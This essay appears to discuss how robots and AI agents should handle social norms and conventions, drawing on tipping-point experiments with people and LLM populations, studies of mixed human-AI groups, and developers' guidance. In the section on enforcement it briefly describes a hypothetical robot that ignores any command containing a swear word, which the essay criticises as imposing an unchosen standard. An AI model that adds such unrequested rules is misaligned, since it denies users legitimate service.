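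It is also hard to recognise when a norm is ending, because the first people to abandon it look just like people breaking it. Coggins and Steinert give the example of Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg, whose casual clothes helped to change what people wear in offices. Twenty years ago, an observer would have thought an office worker who dressed like them had misunderstood the dress code. A robot that treats such people as offenders may slow the change by making the old norm look more secure than it is. If the robot copies them and the change never comes, it will have broken the norm too.

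The robot can judge whether a norm has weakened better by watching how people react to breaches than by counting them. If colleagues used to comment on a missing tie and no longer do, the norm has probably weakened, even if most people still wear one. But under pluralistic ignorance, people may keep objecting to breaches they privately welcome. Coggins and Steinert therefore suggest holding group discussions in which people can say whether they really endorse a norm, and retraining robots on recent material.

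### How machines could freeze or tip a convention

Every time an agent follows a convention in public, it sets another precedent. One agent makes little difference, but a developer may run thousands of copies of the same model, and they are likely to act alike.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 copies of a small GPT model repeatedly chose between two roads. When a message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes. When the researchers added a sentence warning that other drivers might switch to that road too, about 96% of the copies crowded onto one road and the average rose to 95 minutes, although any of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Groups of people given the same message and warning stayed close to an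 even split. The experiment shows that one sentence can lead nearly all copies of a model to make the same choice, though choosing a road differs from following a convention because drivers do best by avoiding what others do.

Whether a bloc of this kind can change a convention depends on its size. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always typed a different one.

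In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and an average of only 6% of the other players had adopted the new name by the end. In the other five, they made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the other players adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which players remember about twelve recent encounters and choose the name that would have earned them the most in those. Suppose 25% of a large group always uses the new name. By chance, about 1.4% of the other players will have met more than six people using it among their last twelve partners, and they will switch. Another 4% will have met exactly six, and half of these might switch too. The new name's share then rises to nearly 28%, which makes others more likely to meet a majority using it,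 and the share keeps growing until almost everyone has switched. If only 20% always use the new name, its share stalls at about 21%. The tipping point in this calculation is just over 24%, close to the 24.3% that Centola and colleagues found for large groups.

Machines that do not adjust to the people around them could also hold a convention in place. If a quarter of the group were machines that always used the old name, people committed to the new one would have to make up almost 29% of the whole group to overturn it. If half of the group were such machines, the new name could never spread beyond the other half. A machine that copied its recent partners would behave like an ordinary player and leave the tipping point at 24%.

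A group of machines could change a convention just as easily. If a developer's update gave every copy of an agent a new default greeting, and those copies took part in a quarter of a community's conversations, they might replace the local greeting without anyone intending it.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their model, a smaller minority can change the convention if people have shorter memories, but it takes a slightly larger one if people are attached to the old convention. The players in the experiment had only money at stake, and nobody disapproved of anyone for using the wrong name. Overturning a social norm, which people defend with sanctions, may well take a larger minority.

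### Groups of language models and mixed groups

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game using only language models. Each group usually consisted of 24 copies of one model. Each copy received points for matching its partner's choice of letter and remembered its last five encounters. Groups of all four models tested reached group-wide conventions. In games with two letters, single copies had no clear preference at first, but the groups came to favour one letter after a few encounters.

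The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2%, about one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. We therefore can't assume that a threshold measured in people applies to machines, or that one model's threshold applies to another.

Copies of a model may also agree for a different reason than people do. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that conventions among open-weight models formed mainly because the copies already preferred the same names on the list. When each copy saw the names in its own order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their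 list at every encounter, so its order cannot explain their results.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, mixed people with copies of a Qwen model in groups of 24. For 40 rounds, randomly paired partners described the same abstract figure and earned more when their descriptions were more similar. The table shows how similar the group's descriptions were at the end.

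| Share of language models | People in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

A few models seemed to help people agree, while larger numbers seemed to make agreement harder until there were enough models to determine the convention. The group with three models described the figure with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". The group with 18 used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and the people in it agreed less with the description they ended up using.

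Judging by the number of participants, there was only one group at each share, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The result at 33.3% also depended on the model, as similarity rose to 0.73 with a weaker version of Qwen. And these groups were forming a new convention, which may be easier to influence than one that people have kept for years.

People also said they were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, except in the group where 75% of the members were models. A minority of machines might therefore need to be larger than a minority of people to have the same effect, at least where people can recognise the machines. In Centola and colleagues' game, players saw only the names their partners typed, so a program could presumably have taken a confederate's place unnoticed.

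Machines may fail to join a convention that people are trying to establish with them. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), one partner described a figure and the other had to pick it out from ten. Pairs of people improved from 81% correct to 93%, and pairs of GPT-5 copies from 56% to 99%. Mixed pairs improved only from 54% to about 70%. Instructing GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions helped the mixed pairs, but they still made more mistakes than pairs of people.

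None of these experiments tested whether a committed minority of machines can overturn a convention that people already follow, or whether machines that never deviate from a convention can stop people from changing it.

### Rules tied to roles and bodies

Some rules may not apply to a machine. Leibo and colleagues note that the same act can be appropriate for a judge but not for a litigant, or permissible for a child but not for an adult. An agent that has seen only judges interrupt people in court has not learned that it may do so too. Other rules assume a body. A robot without hands cannot follow a custom of shaking hands, but the Awá custom of fitting an arrow to its owner's height does not specify who makes the arrow.

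By contrast, a rule about the product can still apply when a machine makes it. The villagers would probably object to bright feathers on an arrow whether a man or a machine made it, because the arrow ends up among them either way. Rules that prevent collisions also apply to anything that moves. The difficult cases are those in which a machine takes over part of a position that has rules about how the person in it should behave.

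Coggins and Steinert describe a care robot that follows the norms of a nurse's bedside manner. It respects patients' privacy and speaks kindly, but cannot give medicine or deal with an emergency. Patients would have to remember not to ask it for more painkillers, even though it behaves like someone who could provide them. A robot that follows a nurse's conventions too well may lead patients to expect a nurse's help.

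Staff who use the robot every day will probably learn quickly what it can do, as people have with cash machines, but a confused patient on a first night in hospital is less likely to. The robot might do better to keep the conventions that make patients comfortable, such as knocking before it enters, and drop those that make it look qualified. People may eventually develop separate conventions for machines, and an agent should then follow those instead of copying the person it replaced.

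### Complying, enforcing and endorsing

An agent that follows a rule does not have to make others follow it. A robot can cover its sensors with a cloth in a temple and say nothing to a bareheaded visitor. Since norms depend on sanctions, an agent that rebukes people for breaking a norm supports it more directly than one that only complies.

Conventions also govern who may enforce a rule. Many people would accept a reminder about their clothes from a host but resent one from another guest, and a newly installed robot has a standing closer to a guest's. Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. Such a robot imposes a standard of speech that its users did not choose, although swearing at a machine harms nobody. They also ask whether a robot should ever stand in for a police officer, since people would then have to accept a machine's authority to punish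 them.

A machine that ignores violations of silly rules can make a group's enforcement look weaker than it is, but only if people treat the machine as a member. If they see it as a guest, it can leave enforcing silly rules to them and still raise an alarm when breaking an important rule puts someone in danger.

An agent can follow a rule without endorsing it, that is, without presenting it as good or right. It can dress its owner in black for a funeral and, if he asks, explain that most mourners there wear black, but not say that they ought to. This distinction matters most under pluralistic ignorance. Coggins and Steinert fear that a robot that follows an unpopular norm will make the norm look popular, and that people who dislike it will feel even more alone. An honest explanation would reduce this effect but not remove it, since most people will see what the robot does without asking why.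 Children in particular may copy it, as they copied a humanoid robot's useless actions.

### Exceptions to a rule without a purpose

An agent that accepts a rule still has to know when people would excuse breaking it. For an important rule, it can often work this out from the rule's purpose. A speed limit protects people from injury, so an ambulance driver may exceed it when delay would endanger the patient more than speeding would endanger others.

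*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* proposes a general method for such cases. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat a rule as the stored result of a bargain that benefits everyone affected. Following the stored rule takes little computation, but an agent that meets an unusual case can simulate the bargain again and ask what the parties would agree to. One way to score a possible agreement *x* is to multiply the gains it brings to each of the *N* people affected, compared with having no agreement:

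Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x).

Suppose a temple requires visitors to cover their heads, and treat the worshippers as a single party. A visitor gains 4 from going in, minus 1 if he has the nuisance of covering his head. The worshippers gain 3 from his visit if he covers his head and 1 if he doesn't. Multiplying the two gains gives 3 × 3 = 9 for covering and 4 × 1 = 4 for going bareheaded, so the parties would agree on the rule. If he has a scalp wound and covering his head would reduce his gain by 3.5 instead of 1, the product for covering is only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and they would agree to let him in bareheaded.

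The agent can find this exception without knowing any purpose of the rule, because it depends only on the burden to the visitor. Other exceptions are harder to find. If the worshippers do not mind bareheaded children, a bareheaded child's visit is worth 3 to them and the agreement scores 4 × 3 = 12, so children are exempt. If they do mind, it scores 4 and children must cover their heads. With a speed limit, the agent could estimate the equivalent numbers from the risk of an accident. Here the worshippers have nothing at stake except whether they would mind, which is part of the convention itself.

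The indirect benefit of silly rules does not help the agent work out the exceptions either. If head coverings are useful because they let people see how well their group enforces its rules, an exemption for children works as well as one for foreigners, as long as everyone knows about it. The agent therefore has to learn such exceptions the way it learned the rule, for example by noticing that nobody objects to bareheaded children or that the Awá wear bright feathers in their headbands.

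Levine and colleagues would have an agent choose how to make a decision by weighing the expected benefit of a better decision against the time and effort of reaching it. By that standard, asking someone about a silly rule is better than simulating a long negotiation, because a simulation can use only what the agent already knows about the worshippers.

### What developers tell their models

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to keep a very strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways. Claude may reach unusual ethical conclusions in discussion, but should take a serious conflict with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. The constitution's examples of these values are moral, such as opposition to murder and lying, so they give little help in deciding whether a dress code is unfair or out of date. Anthropic also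 warns that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so mistakes can compound, and asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI treats some defaults as guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. This works well when the user is the only listener, but it does not settle what a robot should do when its owner is happy to ignore a local custom and the neighbours are not.
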